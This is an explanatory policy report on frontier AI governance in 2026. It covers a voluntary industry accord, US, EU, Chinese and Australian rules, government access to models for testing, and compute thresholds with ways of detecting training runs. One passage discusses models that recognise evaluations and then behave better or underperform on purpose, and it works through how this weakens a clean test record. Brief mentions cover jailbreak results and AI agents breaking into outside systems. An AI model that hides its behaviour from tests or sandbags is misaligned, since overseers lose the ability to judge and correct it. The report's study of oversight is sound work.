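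Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on 29 September 2026. Microsoft's and Amazon's representatives came to the lunch but didn't sign. The text is about a page long and commits the companies to four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
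- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board

Many developers already had internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring point out, so part of the Accord was a promise to keep doing what they were doing. The commitment to an outside auditor was more demanding, but the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It leaves the signatories to meet regularly and agree on standards among themselves, and it has no penalties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and told companies to police themselves. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the measures into law "over time".

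Officials met the companies again on 3 December and secured deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for its internal controls and "will aim" to have its board committee meet. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists these milestones from a White House statement. They make it easier to check whether a company has kept its word, but they don't specify what the auditor may examine, and there is no penalty for missing them.

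The Accord could still matter a lot. Once six developers have publicly accepted outside audits, they'll find it awkward to tell Congress that audits are unworkable. But a company that helps write a voluntary text can later present it as the obvious basis for a binding one. Congress may then debate how to enforce Zuckerberg's four layers instead of whether they're the right ones.

### Congress after the midterms

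Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026. The main candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. In exchange, as first written, it would stop states from adding new duties on the same subjects. The industry has wanted this kind of federal preemption for years. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

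The bill's duties reflect what companies and their critics already agree on. The Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that both the large developers and safety advocates support disclosure, transparency and outside audits. Much of developers' influence on American law probably works this way, because companies don't need to write a bill if legislators short of time begin with provisions that companies won't fight.

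Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which changed the bargaining. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws survive and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The full text wasn't yet public at the end of the month. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

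A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system. It remains in committee, though its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wanted it passed before the end of the year. He and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing. The break-in began inside a test, with an unreleased model, so the definitions may well miss the incident that prompted the bill. An engineer at any of the companies or at a government testing institute could have quickly pointed this out.

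### China and Australia

Research on how China makes its AI rules describes developers contributing to them, even though no company there could run a public campaign against the Communist Party's policy. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, has traced ideas in the regulations to academics, think tanks and company researchers. In one of his examples, the technology company Tencent promoted the term "deep synthesis" as a more neutral alternative to "deepfake", and regulators then used it in the title of their 2022 rules.

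China's 2023 rules on generative AI also became milder between the draft and the final version. The draft required providers to ensure that their training data was truthful and accurate. The final version required them to take effective measures to improve its quality, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. Officials made these changes after companies and academics took part in a public comment period. The government also had its own reason to relax the rules, since it wanted Chinese AI companies to grow. The rules mainly cover public-facing services and the content they may produce, so they are only partly comparable to Western rules on catastrophic risk. Still, the changes suggest that even a state with great power over its companies asks them what is workable.

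Australia has no frontier developer, and its government has had officials draft the rules. It dropped a planned AI Act in 2025. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course and assigned a new Office of AI in his department to design national standards "in consultation with industry and trading partners", as Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* puts it. Public consultation ran until 9 October, according to International Business Times Australia's *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

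One day before the deadline, Australia's assistant minister Andrew Charlton said that the government was considering what amounts to a management-based rule. iXBT's *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026) reports that he argued voluntary codes are too weak when companies are competing hard, and detailed rules soon go out of date. His models were workplace safety, banking supervision and parts of aviation. California chose a similar approach, so Australian officials may have arrived at the type of rule that developers prefer without much pressure from developers.

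The November announcement was tougher. It came with 18 recommendations from a review that government agencies carried out after the OpenAI break-in at the health-statistics portal. Ministers accepted them all, including one to consider criminal law reform. They also proposed compulsory independent evaluation of models by Australia's AI Safety Institute, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. This would go further than California's or New York's requirements. There is no draft bill yet, and in July the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027.

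Australia's independence from developers also has limits. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. Albanese has said that trying to legislate for every risk could mean "Australia missing out on investment altogether". A government worried about losing investment will soften some rules before any company asks it to.

### What the research on influence can measure

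For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. They asked what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were trying to influence policy, and how. Experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over what policymakers discuss, in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and information management in 9. They worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others.

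These numbers count the experts who mentioned each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. Agenda-setting could top the list because it is the most powerful channel or just because it is the easiest to notice from outside. The interviews also predate every American law and order discussed here.

Birhane and colleagues drew on existing research and journalism to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, then looked for them in news reports. They tested the list on 25 articles, applied it to 75 more from Reuters, and found 249 instances across all 100. The most common categories were influence over public discussion and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of existing laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition. The companies usually argued that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape,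 and that the national interest requires a light touch.

Journalists are far more likely to write about a lawsuit or a leaked lobbying paper than about a routine meeting where officials ignored what a company wanted, so counting instances in the news can't show how often companies succeed. Elusion of law is also mostly about how companies behave under existing rules, so much of the total provides little evidence of who wrote those rules. Birhane and colleagues say they don't try to quantify how much capture occurs.

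Neither study can show what the rules would have been without developers' influence, because there is no comparable government that developers left alone. The RAISE Act offers better evidence than most cases, since researchers can compare its June and December texts. But the comparison shows only what changed, and Hochul might have wanted something like California's law even if no technology company had contacted her.

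Drafting histories are also biased, because they cover only the rules that were adopted. If capture mainly prevents regulation, as Wei and colleagues' experts feared, the best evidence of it is in bills that failed or were never introduced. SB 1047 is one of these. Australia's abandoned AI Act and the delayed British AI bill might be others. Birhane and colleagues list the British delay among the ways governments have weakened oversight. Ministers can have many reasons for dropping a bill, however, and nobody has to publish them.

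### Has any binding rule been written without developers?

Developers had some input into all of the binding frontier rules covered here. They contributed to the EU Code, endorsed or opposed the US state bills, and commented on China's drafts. It would be hard to exclude them completely in any democracy, since companies can write to legislators like anyone else.

A more useful test is whether developers lost on something important. Among the rules in force, the AI Act's own articles on general-purpose models probably come closest to meeting it. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy wanted to leave such models to self-regulation through codes of conduct, and European developers lobbied in the same direction. The European Parliament insisted on binding duties and largely got them, with closer supervision for the biggest models. The legislators then left the details to the Code, which brought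 developers back into the process.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a ban on unreasonably risky releases over the industry's objections, but that version never took effect. Australia could go further than both if its parliament makes independent evaluation compulsory. The ministers and agencies behind that proposal have yet to decide what evaluators may see and what penalty a company would face for refusing, and they plan to consult on both.

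## Can a government test a model whose developer does not want it tested?

Evaluators' access to a model largely determines what they can prove about it, and Australia has not yet settled what access they will have. Any government can download and test an open-weight model, or buy an account and test a commercial model to some extent. But to test a model before release or without its safeguards, it needs the developer's agreement or a legal power to order access. The US and UK governments have relied on agreement. The EU has had such a power since August 2026, and before that it spent months trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos.

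### What each level of access shows

An official who wants to know whether a model gives substantial help with a cyberattack can start with the public interface, as any customer would. If the model writes working attack code, the official has an answer, but the official learns little from a refusal, because it may come from a filter that a patient attacker could get around. The company can also see the official's queries, close the account, or update the model during the test.

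Testing a version with reduced safeguards helps to separate what the model can do from what its safeguards block. If this version completes 60 of 100 simulated attacks and the public version completes 5, the model is capable of serious harm, but its safeguards stopped most of the attacks in these tests. If both versions complete 5, the safeguards made little difference.

Visible reasoning is the text a model generates while working through a problem, before it answers. It can show whether the model failed for lack of knowledge or made a slip that another attempt would fix. Companies often hide this text from customers or show them only a summary. Even the full text is imperfect evidence, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the answer.

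Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, shows what a determined attacker could turn a model into. A tester can train away the model's refusals and then measure what it can do. A tester who has the weights can do this on government machines, where the company can't observe it, and can also examine or alter the model's internal activity as it runs.

Even with the weights, a tester can't tell what the company did without internal records such as training data, earlier test results and logs of use. The training data might contain the test questions, for example, which would make a good score meaningless.

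The table shows what a government can get without the developer's help or a legal order.

| Level of access | Model on the developer's servers | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Yes, after release, as a customer | Yes |
| Reduced safeguards | Only by finding ways around them | Yes, by removing them |
| Visible reasoning | Often only a summary | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the company sells it, on its terms | Yes |
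| Weights | No | Yes |
| Internal records | No | Only what the developer publishes |

CAISI has already tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It needed no permission from the company or from China because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025) compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

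A US agency comparing Chinese models with American ones isn't a neutral judge, but anyone who doubts the DeepSeek results can download the same weights and repeat the tests. The bigger drawback is that a government that relies on published weights gets them on the same day as everyone else, including attackers.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI's predecessor signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. By May 2026 CAISI had agreements with five developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which customers cannot buy.

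Developers have reasons to agree to government testing. Government testers may have classified information about threats, and a company can reassure customers by saying the government has tested its model. But the company still decides which model to supply and when, even under the voluntary framework in the June 2026 executive order.

UK AISI has also gained access to models without a law that compels developers to provide it. It had tested at least 16 models by April 2026, including three frontier models before public launch, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. On those figures, even a well-connected institute did much of its testing after launch. The Decoder attributes the institute's success to £100 million in public funding, more than 100 technical staff, and recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

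A tester that needs a company's agreement also wants to be invited back, which could make it reluctant to publish results that embarrass the company. Neither institute is known to have softened a finding for this reason, though outsiders would struggle to tell if one had.

### The dispute over Mythos

The Mythos case is the best test so far of what happens when a government wants access to a model and the developer hasn't offered it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. UK AISI tested the model that month and published its assessment. AISI found a significant improvement over earlier models, but couldn't say for certain whether Mythos could successfully attack a well-defended system.

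European agencies had much less information. The Decoder reports that Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic about Mythos. Those talks had given the German agency some understanding of how the model worked, but no chance to test it.

By May, the European Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and still had no access to its Mythos model. OpenAI had offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being asked, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, its spokesman Thomas Regnier avoided the question.

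Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, asking that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, get access to such models. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined because of short notice, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*.

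Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model. By then the model was Mythos 5, which selected partners had already had for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). ENISA did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Neither did UK AISI, according to an unnamed person cited by Business Standard, so testing one version did not entitle UK AISI to test the next.

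### Why the EU waited

Until late May, the main cause of the delay was Anthropic's choice of whom to admit. The Decoder argues that Europe lacked an institution that could deal with the company on equal technical terms. This is partly right, but the AI Office did have some capacity. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of parliament the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit. Weak capacity may have made Anthropic cautious, but it didn't make access impossible, since OpenAI made its offer to the same Commission in May.

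After Anthropic made its offer, the two sides spent months negotiating the type and scope of ENISA's access. The terms they disagreed about don't appear in the published accounts. Some caution would have been reasonable, because a model that is very good at finding security flaws is valuable to thieves. When Politico asked in May how the EU would protect a model in its care, Regnier gave no specifics.

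The White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to Mythos. It later eased the restrictions but left foreign institutions' access unresolved, according to Business Standard. The newspaper didn't report how many weeks this added, so it's unclear how much of the summer's delay was due to the White House and how much to the negotiators.

The EU also had no power to order access until 2 August, and the power might not have covered Mythos even then. The AI Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico in April that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic hadn't released Mythos there. Commission guidelines also treat a company's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU. That might have brought Mythos under the Act, but in April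 the Commission said only that it was examining the possible implications.

ENISA got access to Mythos 39 days after the EU's new powers began. Clubic notes that the Commission hasn't said whether political pressure helped, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The prospect of a formal order may have encouraged Anthropic to provide access. But the UK tested Mythos without any such power, and OpenAI made its May offer before the EU had one. In September, OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra about a week after launch. A company that wants to provide access can evidently do so quickly, with or without a law. Anthropic never refused outright, so the Mythos case doesn't show whether a law would have worked on a company that did.

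### How the EU can order access

The compulsory route starts with *Article 91* of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission request the technical and safety documentation that a provider must keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. Before the request is sent, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The Office treats informal compliance talks as its "first tool of choice", according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

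The AI Office's first letters under Article 91 were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a company into thinking it need not answer. Under EU competition law, a company may leave a simple request unanswered but must answer a request made by decision. The AI Act makes the same distinction for some AI systems (products built on models), as Mondaq explains. But for models, Article 91 provides only one kind of request, and the provider "shall supply the information requested".

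Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider that refuses access to its model, fails to answer a request for information, or gives a misleading answer. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92* if the documents are not enough to assess compliance. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. In both cases it must first consult a board of member states' representatives. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, the Act's scientific panel of independent experts can prompt a systemic-risk investigation by majority vote, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

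The Commission can run the evaluation itself or appoint outside experts. When it checks whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an appointment, but only the Commission can end it.

At this stage the Commission acts by decision. Article 92 mentions access through interfaces (APIs) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which left room for argument about how much access a company had to give. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) leaves much less room. The decision must specify the means of access, the conditions and the deadline. It can require access to the weights, to the servers that host the model, and to everything the company's own employees can use. Evaluators can also inspect and change the model's internal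 state while they interact with it. The Commission can make the company switch off logging, so that the company doesn't see what the evaluators are trying.

Together, the two articles cover every level of access in the table above. Employee-level access should include the model versions without refusals that companies often keep for their own staff, and Article 91 covers internal records. But neither article lets officials enter a developer's offices or question its engineers. The AI Office can do both when it investigates certain AI systems, according to Mondaq, but that provision does not cover models.

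A company could also keep refusing access. Before fining it, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and the company can then challenge the fine in court. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 between April and September. At that pace, a fine for withholding a model could easily come after the company had replaced that model.

### The first requests

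The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, which must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that weekend, which *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (Boursorama, 2026) quotes.

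One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. Virkkunen later named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

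ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by 9 November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. The Office had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time about incidents. The first step of the compulsory route was therefore working, but it produces only the companies' own accounts. The power to order access to a model still appears to be unused.

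The Commission is preparing to use this power. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure environments in which to test models itself and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Although the Commission can give orders, it has found it useful to discuss the arrangements with the companies first.

On 27 November the AI Office also invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work with a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, how to settle disputes about widening an evaluation, and on what grounds a company may redact or delay the report. Agreeing on standard answers in advance could prevent another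 months-long negotiation like the one over Mythos. Embedded evaluators could also talk to a company's engineers, which Articles 91 and 92 don't guarantee.

### Whether compelled access is as good

A willing developer provides help that is hard to write into an order. Its engineers know which prompts, tools and settings get the best performance out of a model. The Commission can demand the weights by a certain date, but it can't make an engineer think hard about why an evaluator's setup keeps failing.

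The developer's cooperation matters much more when a test finds nothing. If evaluators get a model to break into a simulated network, they have shown that it can, even if the developer was reluctant to help. If they fail, the model may be incapable, or they may have used it badly. A government can therefore prove that a model is dangerous without the developer's cooperation, but it will have trouble showing that the model is safe. A developer that wants to release the model benefits from a weak test unless the regulator requires evidence that the evaluators used the model well before accepting a clean result.

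A reluctant company might also supply a slow or outdated version. The EU's rules partly address this, since they let the Commission set minimum speeds and they ban constraints that materially impede an evaluation. Evaluators can also run the same prompts on the supplied copy and the public one and look for odd differences, but only if the model has been released.

Compulsory testing also has advantages. An evaluator with a legal right of access doesn't need to stay on good terms with the company to see its next model. If logging is turned off, the company can't learn the test questions and train later models on them. A developer that cooperates willingly may still want to watch the tests, if only to learn from them.

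Neither kind of access fully deals with models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Test scenarios often look artificial, and a model's training data may include descriptions of similar ones. Some models have remarked in their visible reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. If a model then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the results are too favourable. A model could also underperform on a test of dangerous skills, which would make it look less capable than it is.

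Even a large test can miss dangerous behaviour. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model does something dangerous in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten test runs and behaves safely in those. In 500 independent runs, evaluators should expect one failure instead of ten, and they have a 37% chance of seeing none. A clean test record can therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe if the model is good at recognising tests.

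Deeper access helps somewhat. Evaluators who can read the model's full reasoning can look for remarks about being in a test, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down. With the weights, they can try to find the internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. These methods are still experimental, and even a developer that cooperates fully may not know whether its model behaves differently in tests. Logs of ordinary use are probably the most direct evidence, because they record what the model does when nobody is testing it. A government can't collect the logs itself, and the developer may have promised its customers to delete them.

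## Can a government find out who is training what without being told?

The European Commission can order a developer to open a model to testers, but only if it knows that the model exists. Outsiders can easily find a model that is on sale, but they have much less evidence of one that is still in training or used only by the developer's staff. But training a frontier model takes vast numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and the companies that supply them keep records. A government can use those records to work out who could be training a large model, although finding out what they are training is much harder.

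### Why laws count training compute

Laws use compute as a stand-in for danger because a model's abilities often become clear only after training or release. Belfield points out that by then, someone may have misused or stolen the model. But developers have to plan a run's compute in advance, so a law can require them to give notice before the run begins. For several years, compute was also a fair guide to a model's abilities. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, researchers found that a model's error in predicting text fell reliably as compute and data grew, so officials could roughly forecast a model's abilities from the size of its training run.

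The EU has two compute thresholds for AI models. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or images. At 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The Commission can change this higher threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, according to the text of the Act at ai-act-law.eu. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the higher threshold, or of expecting it to. PPC Land reports that the notice must include the provider's estimate of the compute and the method behind it.

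California and New York set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In both states, the heaviest duties fall only on developers that also pass the $500 million revenue test.

The standard estimate of training compute is a short multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words in the training text. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and for those only the active parameters count.

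Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's presumption applies to this model, but California's law doesn't, because the total is less than a quarter of the state's threshold of 10^26. To reach that threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* put leading models at around 15 trillion in early 2025.

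The formula works well when the parameter and token counts are both public. Meta reported 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and the formula gives the same total. Anyone can count an open-weight model's parameters, but the number of tokens has to come from the developer. For most closed models, the developer publishes neither number.

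The European Commission relies on developers to calculate their own training compute. Its 2025 guidelines include an annex on the subject, and according to the law firm BCLP, providers can use either of two methods. They can track how much their chips were used, or calculate the number of operations from the model's architecture. Both methods start from the company's internal figures.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the main run, so the model in the example would come under the law if its developer used another 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP to improve it. The law even covers a developer that has started a run and "intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, an intention that nobody outside the company can observe.

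### Compulsory reporting in the United States

For about a year, the US government made developers report to it. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) told the Department of Commerce to collect information from companies developing the most powerful models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information about industries important to national defence. According to a proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024), this power allows officials to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony.

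Because the government was using a defence law, it had to make its case on defence grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also handles export controls, reasoned that arms makers would build these models into their products and that adversaries might use them to develop weapons. It concluded that it needed to know which American companies were making the models and how safe and secure the models were. This reasoning covers cyberattacks and biological weapons fairly well, but it would be harder to apply to harms unrelated to security.

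On 26 January 2024 the Bureau sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that companies would have to share safety test results but did not yet have to follow a common testing standard. A more basic limit was that the Bureau could send the survey only to companies it already knew about.

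The rule the Bureau proposed that September would have required companies to report their own work. Anyone in the United States, and any American company's foreign branch, would have had to email the Bureau each quarter if they had carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, had a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second, or planned to do either within six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company that stopped such work would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

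The Bureau could have compared its list of clusters with its list of runs and asked about any cluster that seemed idle. A cluster at the reporting threshold has about 100,000 chips of the H100 class (Nvidia's H100, a common unit of comparison, performs about 10^15 operations a second). At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips complete a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting runs, in 29 days. But a cluster half that size could complete the same run in two months, and its owner would have had to report only the run. If the owner didn't report it, the Bureau would have had no report of the cluster to make it suspicious.

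Even after its survey, the Bureau estimated that "between zero and 15" companies exceeded the thresholds. It may have been vague on purpose, since the law protects what companies tell it. But although the Bureau has the power to take sworn testimony, it publicly relied on outside estimates, from a public tracker run by the research group Epoch AI, when it said that hardly any model then in use had needed 10^26 operations to train.

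President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The Bureau had not finalized its rule by then. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order reporting again, as long as Congress keeps the relevant powers in force.

No federal reporting duty of this kind has replaced it. Under the voluntary framework in Trump's June 2026 order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than on training compute. These tests measure danger better than compute does, but officials can only test models they have, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers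 decline to take part.

The remaining compulsory duties come from the EU and American states. New York will require a registration statement from January 2027. It covers contact details and ownership, though the state's financial regulator can ask for more, so New York will have a list of companies but not necessarily of their models. A company that fails to file may have to pay $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company large enough to have to file.

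### Records that developers don't control

A government that doesn't want to depend on developers' reports can start with their suppliers. Belfield notes that only one to three companies in the world can carry out each of many steps in making advanced AI chips. By comparison, each item on the main international list of nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few sellers' sales records would therefore show where most of the chips went.

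Sales records give an almost exact count of the chips but much less information about who is using them, because buyers rent chips out, resell them and move them between countries. Export licences cover only sales abroad, so an American company buying American chips for an American data centre needs none. Google designs its own AI chips, and there is no sale to record for those it uses itself. As a remedy, Belfield proposes a registry to number every advanced chip and track it from owner to owner, with random audits.

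Cloud companies know more, because they know which customer used how many chips and for how long. By January 2024 the Commerce Department had drafted a rule for American cloud companies that provide servers to foreign AI developers, according to Boak. Reports under such a rule could reveal a foreign company's large training run without that company's help. They would not cover domestic customers, or developers that run their own data centres and so have no separate provider to report on them.

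Even with a cloud company's records, a government may not be able to tell whether a training run crossed a legal threshold. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 H100-class chips for 60 days. At full speed they would perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. The total would be 7.8 × 10^25 at 30% of full speed, which is below California's threshold, and 1.3 × 10^26 at 50%, which is above it. The provider may not know what percentage of full speed the chips reached, or whether the customer was training a model at all.

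Belfield describes a technical proposal for narrowing this gap. An auditor would send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an unreported run. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use but not what it was computing. This would protect trade secrets, but it could also make a chip serving customers hard to distinguish from one training a secret model.

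Electricity is harder to hide than chips. A large AI data centre needs as much power as a city, so the owner has to apply for a grid connection, and the utility meters what the site uses. The meter readings are accurate, but the applications are less so because companies often ask for capacity years before they need it. The utility's records would also not include power that a company generates itself, as xAI has done with gas turbines for its data centres around Memphis. A regulator could look for such turbines in air-pollution permits.

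Satellite images show buildings going up and, in many designs, the cooling equipment outside them. Because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, the cooling limits how much power the site can draw. Analysts can estimate that limit by counting coolers, but they must guess how many are spares. If one in five is a spare and they count them all, the estimate will be 25% too high. The images also do not show whether the racks inside are full. But any government can buy them, so this method is open to countries with no chip industry and no frontier developer.

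Outside researchers such as Epoch combine these sources with company statements. Their estimates for data centres are based on things people can see or meter. Estimates for closed models are less reliable, because errors in separate guesses multiply. If an analyst knows a model's parameters and tokens each only to within a factor of two, the compute estimate could be off by a factor of four in either direction. With a central estimate of 5 × 10^25, the true figure could be from 1.25 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The analyst could be confident that the model is above the EU's threshold but could not tell whether it is above California's.

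### What one data centre could train

Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operational AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. That figure is enough to estimate a rough upper limit on what the site could train.

By Nvidia's specifications, an eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other overheads bring this to about 1.4 kilowatts, so at 946 megawatts the site could power about 676,000 chips. Nvidia rates each chip at just under 10^15 operations a second for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Meta reported that its chips achieved between 38% and 43% of their maximum speed when it trained Llama 3, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, the site would perform 2.7 × 10^20 operations a second, or about 2.1 × 10^27 in 90 days.

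xAI has been buying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for Colossus 2. Each draws more power than an H100, perhaps 1.9 kilowatts with overheads, but does about two and a half times as much work, so the estimate based on H100s is probably too low. The table shows how the result changes with the choice of chip and other assumptions.

| Assumption | Operations in 90 days | Multiple of California's threshold |
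|---|---|---|
| H100-class chips at 40% of maximum speed | 2.1 × 10^27 | 21 |
| The same chips at 30% | 1.6 × 10^27 | 16 |
| Half of the site trains, half serves customers | 1.1 × 10^27 | 11 |
| Blackwell chips at 40% | 3.9 × 10^27 | 39 |
| One-tenth of the site trains | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2 |

Every row is above the threshold, so a regulator who knew only the size of the site could be confident that its owner was able to train a model that California's law covers. This helps the regulator decide whom to question, but the calculation gives only an upper bound. In those 90 days the owner could have trained one enormous model, trained twenty smaller ones, or used the site only to answer customers' questions, and the electricity bill might be similar in each case.

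The bound is also too loose to catch a single run. At full use, the site on H100-class chips would reach the EU's threshold in about ten hours and California's in a little over four days. A monthly bill or an occasional satellite picture wouldn't isolate a run that short. Hourly meter readings might do better, because a chatbot's use probably varies with the time of day, while a training run continues overnight. But a company that wanted to hide a run could fill the chatbot's quiet hours with other work.

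### What stays hidden

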